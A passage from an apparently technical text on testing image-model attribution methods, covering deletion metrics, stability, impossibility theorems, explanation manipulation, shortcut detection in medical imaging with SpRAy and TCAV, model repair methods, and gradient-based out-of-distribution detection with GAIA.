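| Lowest intensity in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| No replacement (the transformer skips the patch) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the two methods were barely better than a random order. Black was outside the pixel range of every test image, so the patches probably disrupted the model wherever they fell. Only the last row avoids unusual pixel values, and there both methods clearly beat the random order. Without the random column, black would have looked like a good choice because every method has a low area with it.

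Deletion and insertion can also disagree for a sound reason. For example, a model might report a pneumothorax with probability 0.9 if it finds the edge of the lung, a region without lung markings, or both, and 0.1 if it finds neither. Suppose an X-ray shows both signs but the map highlights only the edge. The probability stays at 0.9 whether we keep only the edge or delete only the edge, so the map seems perfect under insertion and worthless under deletion. This happens because the edge is sufficient for the output but not necessary. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and conclude that evaluators have to justify their criterion by what the explanation is for. A developer should insert a hospital marker to test whether it could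 drive the output by itself, and delete it to test whether a diagnosis depends on it.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) found that the ranking of attribution methods varied widely from one image to the next. Averages over many images can hide this variation, which matters for a runtime monitor because it has to assess single cases. Some metrics cannot distinguish the methods even on average. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods with faithfulness correlation, which compares the attribution of random groups of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are altered. All average scores lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). They used groups of 224 pixels, less than half a percent of each image, which may have been too few to change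 the output much.

A good deletion score shows that the output depends on the highlighted pixels, at least for the chosen replacement, but not that those pixels are valid evidence. If a model mistakes a skin fold for a pneumothorax, deleting the fold will lower the pneumothorax score, so a map that highlights the fold will score well on the test.

### Repeating the reading and comparing explainers

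An explanation map should stay nearly the same when nothing important has changed. To test this, a developer adds slight noise to an input, confirms that the model's output has barely changed, and computes the map again. Nishankar and colleagues used a metric based on the largest change in the map over three altered copies of each image, with lower scores meaning more stable maps. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.2 on a standard vision transformer. A few images caused most of the increase. In a rerun on 100 images, the median was 2.0 and the worst value was 523. Grad-CAM++ divides by a combination of higher derivatives that can come close to zero, which probably explains the extreme values.

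A method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable but uninformative. The most stable method in the benchmark, Attention Rollout, produced nearly flat maps whose peak fell on the object hardly more often than a random point would. When a check uses an explanation score, it is useful to compare the noise in the score with its distance from the alarm threshold. If enrichment varies by 0.1 when slight noise is added to the same X-ray, a difference of 0.05 between two patients is not meaningful.

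Developers can also run several explainers on the same case. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explainers disagree about the same prediction. One of their measures is feature agreement:

agreement = (features in the top k of both explanations) / k

This number should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. In one of their experiments, the data had seven features and k was five, so two random rankings would share on average 25/7, or about 3.6, of their top five features, which is an agreement of 0.71.

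On photographs, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, but only 0.001 between SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. The two correlations are not directly comparable because the first pair of methods scored image regions and the second pair scored single pixels.

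Agreement between explainers is only weak evidence that they are faithful to the model. KernelSHAP works much as LIME does, so both can make the same mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models so that explainers agree on them to an adjustable degree, so high agreement on such a model partly reflects its training.

Disagreement between two methods also does not prove that either is wrong. In the earlier example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 3 is 0, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 1. Both values are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change at x = 3, while Integrated Gradients measures the whole rise from the baseline. A monitor that treats disagreement as a warning sign therefore needs separate evidence that disagreement is higher on wrong outputs.

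### Planting known bugs

A more direct test is to damage a model deliberately and see whether its explanations reveal the damage. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) did this with four kinds of bug. It measured the visual similarity of explanation maps with SSIM, an index that equals 1 for identical images.

| Bug | How they created it | Result |
|---|---|---|
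| Spurious background | They placed every bird on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | The maps highlighted the background |
| Wrong training labels | They flipped 10% of the labels | Maps for a mislabelled image looked much as they did with the correct label (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99) |
| Reset weights | They randomised a trained network from the output down | Guided Backprop, DeconvNet, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and some variants of layer-wise relevance propagation did not respond to changes in the higher layers |
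| Unfamiliar input | They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other images | Maps often looked like those from a network trained on clothing |

The methods that missed the reset weights all modify the backward pass through the network and favour positive contributions. No method reliably revealed wrong labels. This makes sense, because a map shows where the evidence is, and a dog mislabelled as a bird is still in the same part of the image. It also suggests that maps may miss errors in which the model uses the right region but classifies it wrongly.

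The result for unfamiliar inputs depends on how the maps are compared. In this test, two networks produced maps of a clothing picture, one trained on clothing and the other on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For Integrated Gradients, the two maps had an SSIM of 0.67 but a rank correlation of −0.002. The rank correlation was within 0.05 of zero for 11 of the 15 methods, although Guided Backprop reached 0.25 and PatternNet 0.32. A person looking at the maps might notice nothing wrong, while rank correlation could detect the difference. In the accompanying user study, participants mostly relied on the predicted labels rather than the maps.

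This experiment compared two models on the same input. A monitor in operation has one model and different inputs, with no second map for reference. The result is therefore a strong reason to distrust visual inspection, but it leaves open whether a monitor can detect unfamiliar inputs from the statistics of their maps.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

Much of the evidence for attribution methods comes from convolutional networks. To test whether it applies to other architectures, Nishankar and colleagues ran their 13 methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids, using the same 1,000 photographs. For each network, they ranked the methods by how often the highest point of the map fell inside a box around the object. The average rank correlation between pairs of networks was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.17 between the convolutional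 network and one transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation.

Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the box around the object for 98% of images on the convolutional network, 93% on a standard vision transformer and 55% on the more efficient transformer. A random point would land inside the box about 60% of the time because the boxes are large. On a stricter measure, the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM scored 0.58 on the convolutional network and 0.27 on the more efficient transformer, while a random map scored 0.18. Attention Rollout and another method designed for transformers worked on only one of the seven newer networks, because the others use forms of attention these methods don't support.

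The networks also differed in size, so architecture may not explain all of the differences. These rankings measure how well a map locates the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water and score badly on location. The deletion tests of Poolpol and colleagues measure dependence on the highlighted pixels. They also favoured Grad-CAM on a transformer, but they covered only one task and a model with 57% accuracy. A manufacturer that replaces a convolutional network with a transformer should repeat all the tests, even if the explanation method stays the same.

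### What attributions cannot establish

Explanations can fail however good the software is. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on some baseline inputs. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

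A model with one input is enough to show the problem. If the baseline is x = 0 and the case to explain is x = 2, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(2) − f(0).

| Model | f(0) | f(2) | Attribution | Effect of a small increase at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| x up to 1, then constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1.5x up to 1, then 2 − x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
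| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

The first three models have the same attribution but respond differently to a change in x. The second and fourth behave identically near x = 2 but have different attributions. So increasing a feature with a positive attribution may not raise the output, and the model may still use a feature with zero attribution.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose someone looks only at the attribution and tries to decide which of two behaviours the model has near the input. For any decision rule, the worst-case results satisfy

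sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

which a coin flip also achieves. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, that some baseline values lie outside the region of interest, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size generally meet the last condition.

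The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, and training might produce better-behaved ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could show if changing one feature by up to 10% of its range would raise the output or noticeably alter it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they were also near chance on images. The image tests concerned single pixels, whereas a developer would more often ask about a whole region.

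Narrower guarantees do exist. The gradient correctly identifies the effect of a sufficiently small change, and most attribution methods are correct for linear models. For larger changes, the tester can query the model directly. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, and the question is whether changing one feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε. Testing n random changes never gives a false positive, and detects a sensitive model with probability of at least

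1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate about 20,000 for ten pixels that can vary together. Testing a specific change, such as removing a known marker, takes far fewer queries than searching through all possible changes.

The theorem rules out some arguments based on explanations, but it does not rule out using explanations to detect errors. Without further evidence, zero attribution for a marker does not show that the model does not use it. A monitor can still learn from labelled cases which maps accompany errors, because this requires only a correlation between maps and errors that holds up in a validation study.

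*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. For example, if a machine has two temperature sensors, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and another run an equally accurate model that relies on the second. A ranking that always puts the same sensor first is wrong for one of these models. One way out is to average over several models and accept that the two sensors tie. If a runtime monitor uses thresholds based on one model's explanations, those thresholds may not suit the retrained model, even if its accuracy is the same.

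### Deliberate manipulation

The output and the explanation are different functions of the input, so one can change while the other stays nearly fixed. Poolpol and colleagues note that researchers have found imperceptible changes to images that substantially alter the attribution map. An attacker could use this to give a wrong output a normal-looking map, or to set off false alarms until the operators switch the monitor off.

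Someone with access to the model can alter the explanation without changing any input. In the table above, the second and fourth models give the same output for every x of 1 or more. If real inputs always fall in that range, swapping one model for the other changes the attribution from 1 to 0 without changing any output seen in use, because the attribution depends on the model's behaviour at a baseline that never occurs in use. LIME and SHAP have a similar weakness because they query the model on artificial inputs, and a model could behave differently on those inputs than on real data. Krishna and colleagues cite published attacks on both methods.

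An explanation can also mislead without any tampering. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) observes that when explanation methods give different results, whoever provides the explanation can choose the one that suits them. A supplier could try several methods and submit the maps that look most reassuring. Customers and auditors can prevent this by specifying the method, its baseline and its settings before they see any results.

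A normal explanation does not prove that nobody has tampered with the input or the model. An explanation-based check may still catch accidental damage, such as corrupted weights, if its method responds to changes in the weights. To guard against attackers, the system needs protections that do not depend on the model's behaviour, such as cryptographic signatures on the model file and authenticated data from cameras and sensors.

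## Finding reliance on spurious cues before release

A model that relies on a spurious cue can pass an ordinary test, because the test images usually come from the same sources as the training images and contain the same cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to recognise breast cancer metastases in microscope images from two hospitals. In the training data, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer images from the other, and the two hospitals' images differ in colour. The network correctly classified 99% of the validation images, which had the same imbalance. On a test set with equal numbers of images from each combination of hospital and diagnosis, its accuracy was 55% overall and 9% on the worst combination.

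A developer who knew about the colour difference could have built that balanced test set at once. An audit with explanations is meant to find cues that nobody has thought of. The auditor computes explanations for a whole dataset and inspects or clusters them to find patterns that a domain expert cannot justify. A pattern may suggest, for example, that the model uses the marker for the patient's left side. To test this, the auditor adds, removes or alters the cue and measures how the output changes, then tests the model on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. Only the search depends on explanations, but the auditor will not test a cue that the search misses.

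### The COVID-19 shortcut

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a network using the same kinds of data. The positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 images gathered from publications and websites, and the negative ones came from a collection of 112,120 taken at a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

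On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the network lost half its predictive performance. Training on the Spanish data and testing on the first dataset also produced a large drop, although the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region. Simpler models did no better. The drop also remained when a Spanish X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so differences in how the datasets defined the disease probably did not cause it. Cues specific to each source were the best remaining explanation, but the external test could not identify them.

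To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues computed attribution maps with Expected Gradients, a form of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also often highlighted side markers, arrows and image edges. The researchers then trained a pair of generative networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and vice versa. The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also different markers and borders. This second method shows how the positive and negative images differ, including in ways the classifier may not use.

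The researchers tested the classifier directly by editing the images. The marker swap mentioned earlier lowered the log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the predicted odds by about a million. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log odds by more than the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's log odds by more. The maps had also highlighted the shoulders, which tend to sit higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57, and only four of 1,000 random patches raised them by more.

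The evidence that the network used shortcuts comes mainly from the external test and these edits, and the maps helped in choosing what to edit. The maps may have been hard to replace for detecting reliance on patient position, because position differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. A network that relied on position would therefore keep some of its accuracy in Spain, and that accuracy would look like skill in the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their results support this for maps followed by experiments, but not for maps alone.

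### Confirming a suspected cue

Suppose a developer suspects that a pneumonia model relies on one hospital's marker. She takes 100 pneumonia films with the marker and 100 healthy films without it, the pattern the model saw in training. She measures accuracy on the original films, again after painting out the marker, and again after moving the marker from each pneumonia film to a healthy one. As a control, she swaps random patches of the same size. Four possible results, with invented numbers, are:

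| Original | Marker removed | Marker transplanted | Random patch swapped | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | The model does not use the marker |
| 95% | 50% | 5% | 95% | The model relies almost entirely on the marker |
| 95% | 90% | 45% | 95% | Either the marker or the disease is enough for a positive output |
| 95% | 70% | 70% | 70% | The editing itself disturbs the model |

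In the second row, the model labels nearly every film healthy once the marker is removed, so it is right only on the healthy half. After the transplant, it relies on the marker and is wrong on nearly all the films. In the third row, removing the marker barely lowers accuracy because the model still detects most of the pneumonia. But it labels almost every healthy film that carries the marker as pneumonia, so testing removal alone is not enough. In the fourth row, the developer needs a less disruptive edit before she can conclude anything about the marker.

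Accuracy may not reveal a cue's partial effect, because the score can change a lot without crossing the decision threshold. The developer should also record the change in the score, separately for sick and healthy patients. If r of n random edits change the score at least as much as editing the suspected cue does, the p-value is (r + 1)/(n + 1). If none of 1,000 random edits does so, the p-value is about 0.001.

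An edited image tests the model only on the developer's imitation of the cue. The last step therefore uses real images in which the cue does not predict the label, such as images of healthy patients from a hospital whose images carry the marker. Delzer and Bender sort images into four groups by class and cue, and report both the average and the lowest of the four accuracies. Finding enough images for the rare groups is often hard. Their validation set of 200 tissue images had only two in each rare group, so a single image could change that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points.

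### Clustering explanations with SpRAy

Inspecting relevance maps one at a time is slow, and a cue that appears in 1% of images is easy to miss. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person can examine a few groups instead of thousands of maps. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from people.

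The maps usually come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron j distributes its relevance Rⱼ among the neurons i that feed it, in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The relevance of all the pixels then adds up to the output score. SpRAy usually shrinks the maps and computes a similarity for each pair of maps a and b:

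s(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

The width σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. In a common version, SpRAy keeps the similarities between near neighbours and sets the rest to zero. If S is the matrix of similarities and D is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the method then finds the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of

L = I − D⁻¹S

Suppose two of four maps highlight a side marker and the other two highlight the lungs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The two zeros mean there are two separate groups, and the eigenvectors (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) show which maps belong to each. Real groups overlap, so analysts look for a jump in the eigenvalues instead of counting zeros. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the eigenvectors as coordinates and plots the maps in two dimensions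 so people can find groups by eye. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans and averages the maps in each group. The shortcut came from a routine preparation step that removes the skull from the image.

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could recover cues they already knew about. It worked almost perfectly on artificial images of squares with light or dark backgrounds, but less well on medical images. One of their datasets contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. Follicle size predicts the stage of growth in these images but is not a valid criterion for it. Of the images SpRAy placed among the small growing follicles, 63% belonged there.

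On the tissue images with the strong imbalance, SpRAy grouped the healthy ones by a black bar that covered part of a few images, and failed to separate them by hospital. All of the images with the bar were healthy, so an auditor would want to test whether the network used it. But the bar also distracted from the colour difference, which was the cue under study.

Automatic clustering almost never gave Delzer and Bender usable groups. They had to outline the groups by eye, after trying many settings, and they knew which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

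### Testing for a named concept

Concept-based methods can distinguish features that overlap in an image, such as the colour of tissue and the shape of its cells, provided that someone names the concept. One of them, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), starts with one set of images that contain the concept, such as a hospital tag, and another set that do not. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart from the activity h of one layer, and its weights give the concept's direction v. If S is the model's score for a class, the sensitivity to the concept is

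∇ₕS · v

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in the concept's direction, v, raises the class score. Because v depends on the example images, researchers train the linear classifier that produces it many times and apply a statistical test to the results.

The example images should all belong to one class. If most of the tagged images show sick patients and most of the others show healthy ones, v will point partly towards the disease, so a high score will not show that the model relies on the tag. The classifier's weights can also pick up noise. Delzer and Bender describe an alternative, v = cov(h, q) / var(q), where q is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the rest.

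### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied whether explanations reveal a spurious cue that the auditor does not know about. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. To create a defective network, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the output switched to the cued class. They classed a network as defective if the output switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

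They tested four attribution methods, TCAV and a method that ranks training images by their influence on an output. When they gave a defective network tagged images, the attribution maps usually highlighted the tag. But the maps of clean networks often highlighted it too. The table gives the similarity (SSIM) between each method's maps and an ideal map that marks only the tag:

| Method | Bone age, defective | Bone age, clean | Dog breeds, defective | Dog breeds, clean |
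|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the gradient map matched the tag better on the clean network than on the defective one. Guided Backprop, which failed the weight-randomisation test, scored highest on both kinds of network, perhaps because a tag has sharp edges.

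An auditor who does not know about the tag may have only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of defective and clean networks on such images and concluded that the maps gave no reliable warning. The maps did differ for bone age, where three of the methods had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the scale they used. But the maps of two clean networks might differ just as much, and an auditor usually has only one network and no clean copy to compare it with.

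The blurred background was even harder to detect. All the attribution methods had difficulty detecting it, as did TCAV, even when the researchers tested for blur specifically. TCAV did detect the tag and the stripes when they tested for those. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, TCAV scores did not differ significantly between clean and defective networks.

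They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people who had not been warned about spurious cues, the median rating for a defective classifier was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or the influence ranking. The explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned, the median was 2 with TCAV and still 3 with the other two methods.

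### Traces that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) obtained a more favourable result with a different kind of test. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using computer-generated images of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to detect which networks relied on the cue. The EDS is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks, where 50% is chance.

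With Integrated Gradients, the accuracy was between 72% and 83% on one set of shapes and above 98% on another. On the second set, it was at least 98% even for images from unrelated classes that did not contain the cue. People could see nothing obviously wrong in those maps.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a test with artificial maps, pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the correct answer, while its EDS was 51%. A high similarity score is therefore hard to interpret without a random map for comparison.

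Adebayo and colleagues studied whether a person can recognise a defect in one network without already knowing what the defect is, whereas Cardozo and colleagues measured whether explanations contain any statistical trace of the defect. Their classifier had learned from 140 labelled networks, half of which relied on the same cue as the defective networks in the test, so the cue was not really unknown. A developer who could train such networks would already suspect the cue, and could test for it more directly by editing images. The classifier may also have recognised some other effect of training on altered images rather than the reliance itself. A useful audit tool would have to recognise cues that were absent from its training, which is harder.

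### When a map looks right

A model can still rely on a shortcut when its saliency map highlights the correct anatomy. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, examined this problem by training networks to ignore everything outside a region that an expert had outlined. Their first task was to distinguish artificial images with one cross from those with two. The position of a small box in the corner also indicated the correct answer in the training images, but the wrong one in the validation images. An ordinary network relied on the box and had a validation AUROC of 0. Penalising attribution outside the crosses moved the maps away from the box and improved the results.

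One network in the same experiment learned from images in which everything outside the crosses had been scrambled. It generalised well, yet its maps still highlighted the box. In the medical images, the hospital or the camera view predicted the disease. Several training methods improved accuracy when that correlation changed, but networks whose maps matched the expert's outline better did not reliably generalise better. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. The colour of a tissue sample, for example, is present in the cancer cells as well as around them.

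Developers can look for some of these cues in the data without using explanations. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained networks to detect a single image property, such as sharpness or contrast, and checked whether that property separated COVID-19 positive X-rays from negative ones. It did in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This approach can find a shortcut before anyone trains a diagnostic model on the data. But it covers only the properties that developers choose to test, and a model trained on the data may not use them.

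### Repairing the model

The most direct repair is to collect new data in which the cue no longer predicts the diagnosis. When that is impossible, developers can change the trained model. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of doing so.

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and cue. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the combinations with the largest errors. P-ClArC uses a concept direction v of length 1 and changes the activity h of a layer to

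h′ = h − v(v · h) + v(v · z)

where z is the average activity for images without the cue. Every image then has the same amount of the cue. If the directions for the cue and the disease overlap, this also removes information about the disease. RR-ClArC retrains the model with a penalty on (∇ₕS · v)², its squared sensitivity to the cue.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) does not need labels for the spurious cue. It makes small, realistic changes to each image until the model's prediction flips, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. For example, if changing only the colour of a healthy image makes the model predict "cancer", CFKD adds the recoloured image as a new healthy example.

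The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups and then the accuracy on the worst group, both as percentages. In the second tissue dataset, only the cancer images came mostly from one hospital.

| Method | Tissue, both classes imbalanced | Tissue, one class imbalanced | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 55.3 / 9.2 | 75.4 / 42.1 | 72.5 / 48.1 |
| DFR | 63.2 / 23.0 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 82.7 / 70.8 |
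| Group DRO | 72.6 / 53.9 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 79.2 / 66.7 |
| P-ClArC | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 76.6 / 66.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3 / 68.7 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 79.8 / 66.7 |
| CFKD | 78.7 / 45.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the best average on six of the nine datasets in the study, which also included artificial images and photographs of faces. On the medical images, no method was consistently best, and CFKD reduced performance for the worst-performing group in the second tissue dataset. The follicle test set has only about 150 images, so small differences there mean little.

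The comparison probably understates how well the simpler methods work. DFR works best on images that the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse training images, with only 32 for each tissue dataset. CFKD used a teacher network trained on balanced data, which a developer with a biased dataset would not have. A human expert replacing the teacher network would have to judge 4,000 altered images for a dataset of 1,000.

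The other four methods require labels showing which images contain the cue. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy's groups instead of the true labels, RR-ClArC's average on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the unrepaired network. Errors in the search can therefore carry over into the repair.

A repaired copy might also serve as a monitor. *DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement between a classifier and a debiased version of it to flag individual errors. If the repaired model replaces the original, the developer has to repeat the confirmation test on images that were not used to choose the repair. The developer also has to search for cues again, because a network that can no longer use tissue colour may have learned to use the black bar.

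## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and population shifts from attributions

A model that has passed an audit for spurious cues will still receive inputs that its developers never tested. A dermatologist may draw on a patient's skin before photographing a mole, or a hospital may begin to admit a different mix of patients. A monitor has to detect the ink from a single image, whereas the change in patients may be visible only across many cases that each look ordinary. Attributions could help with both problems, partly because they should not change if new patients differ only in a feature that the model ignores.

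### GAIA: abnormal gradients inside the network

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, observed that attribution maps for unfamiliar photographs often appear scattered and meaningless, and looked for the cause in the gradients used to compute the maps. Let S be the score of the predicted class and Fₖ a feature map inside the network. The gradient ∂S/∂Fₖ(i, j) measures how strongly S responds to the cell in row i and column j of that map. In a network with ReLU units, many of these gradients are exactly zero because inactive units in later layers block the cell's effect. Chen and colleagues found far fewer zeros for unfamiliar images, especially in the deeper layers.

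Their first score, GAIA-Z, counts the gradients that are not zero:

zₖ = (cells of map k with a non-zero gradient) / (HW)

GAIA-Z = √(Σ zₖ²)

The score is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared fractions of non-zero gradients in every feature map of the chosen layers. In a network with two maps of four cells each, a familiar image might give one non-zero gradient in the first map and two in the second, for a score of √((1/4)² + (2/4)²) = 0.56. An unfamiliar image might give three and four, for a score of √((3/4)² + (4/4)²) = 1.25. Any threshold between the two scores separates the images. Squaring gives more weight to maps with large values. Chen and colleagues found that this worked better than a plain sum, in which many small values from shallow layers can hide a few large ones.

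They also prove that a feature whose gradient is zero throughout the analysis receives zero attribution. The proof connects the count to the cluttered maps, but it does not explain why unfamiliar images should produce fewer zeros, which is an empirical observation.

The second score, GAIA-A, starts from the average gradient over each feature map, which is the weight that Grad-CAM gives to the map. Unfamiliar images tend to produce more extreme averages. Chen and colleagues split the calculation at the network's last feature map:

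aₖ = |average gradient from map k to the last map| / √|average gradient from the last map to L|

GAIA-A = √(Σ aₖ²)

Here L is the sum of the logarithms of all the class probabilities. With C classes, the derivative of L with respect to the score of class j is 1 − Cpⱼ, where pⱼ is that class's probability. If a model with ten classes spreads its probability evenly, this derivative is zero for every class. If it gives one class a probability of 1, the derivative is −9 for that class and 1 for the others. The denominator therefore tends to be large when the model is confident, which lowers the GAIA-A score. GAIA-A is thus partly a confidence score, but the inner gradients also contribute. On ImageNet, the numerator and denominator each reached an AUROC of about 0.85 alone and 0.92 together.

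The table gives FPR95 as of 2023. FPR95 here means the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Each figure is an average over several collections of unfamiliar images, such as house numbers, scenes and textures.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence baseline | 50.6% | 82.8% | 77.0% |
| Best other method tested | 26.4% | 74.5% | 32.2% |
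| GAIA-Z | 3.3% | 29.1% | 52.9% |
| GAIA-A | 12.7% | 69.0% | 37.4% |

GAIA-Z performed far better than the other methods on the small CIFAR photographs, but neither score was the best on ImageNet. Some failures are also not visible in the averages. With a second network trained on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z accepted only 15% of the house numbers but 87% of the images from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The confidence baseline accepted 77% of the TinyImageNet images.

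Chen and colleagues describe the method as free of settings to tune, but users still have to choose the layers. The CIFAR results use all four blocks of the network, while the ImageNet results use only the last block. Using all four blocks on ImageNet raises GAIA-A's FPR95 from 37.4% to 42.4%. The final feature map is useless for GAIA-Z in networks that average their maps and apply a linear layer, because the gradient there is the same for every image with the same predicted class.

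### Comparison with distance and confidence scores

GAIA's advantage seems to depend on how the network was trained. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on pairs of networks with similar architecture and accuracy. One network in each pair was trained only for the task, while the other was first trained on a much larger image collection and then fine-tuned for the task.

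The comparison includes two distance scores, which measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis score uses the distance to a class average, scaled by the spread of the features, and the nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to similar training images. The table gives the AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar images.

| Method | CIFAR-100, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, from scratch |
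|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence baseline | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.617 | 0.715 |
| GAIA-A | 0.813 | 0.858 | 0.474 | 0.879 |
| GAIA-Z | 0.640 | 0.886 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.907 | 0.837 | 0.747 | 0.436 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.839 | 0.730 | 0.613 |

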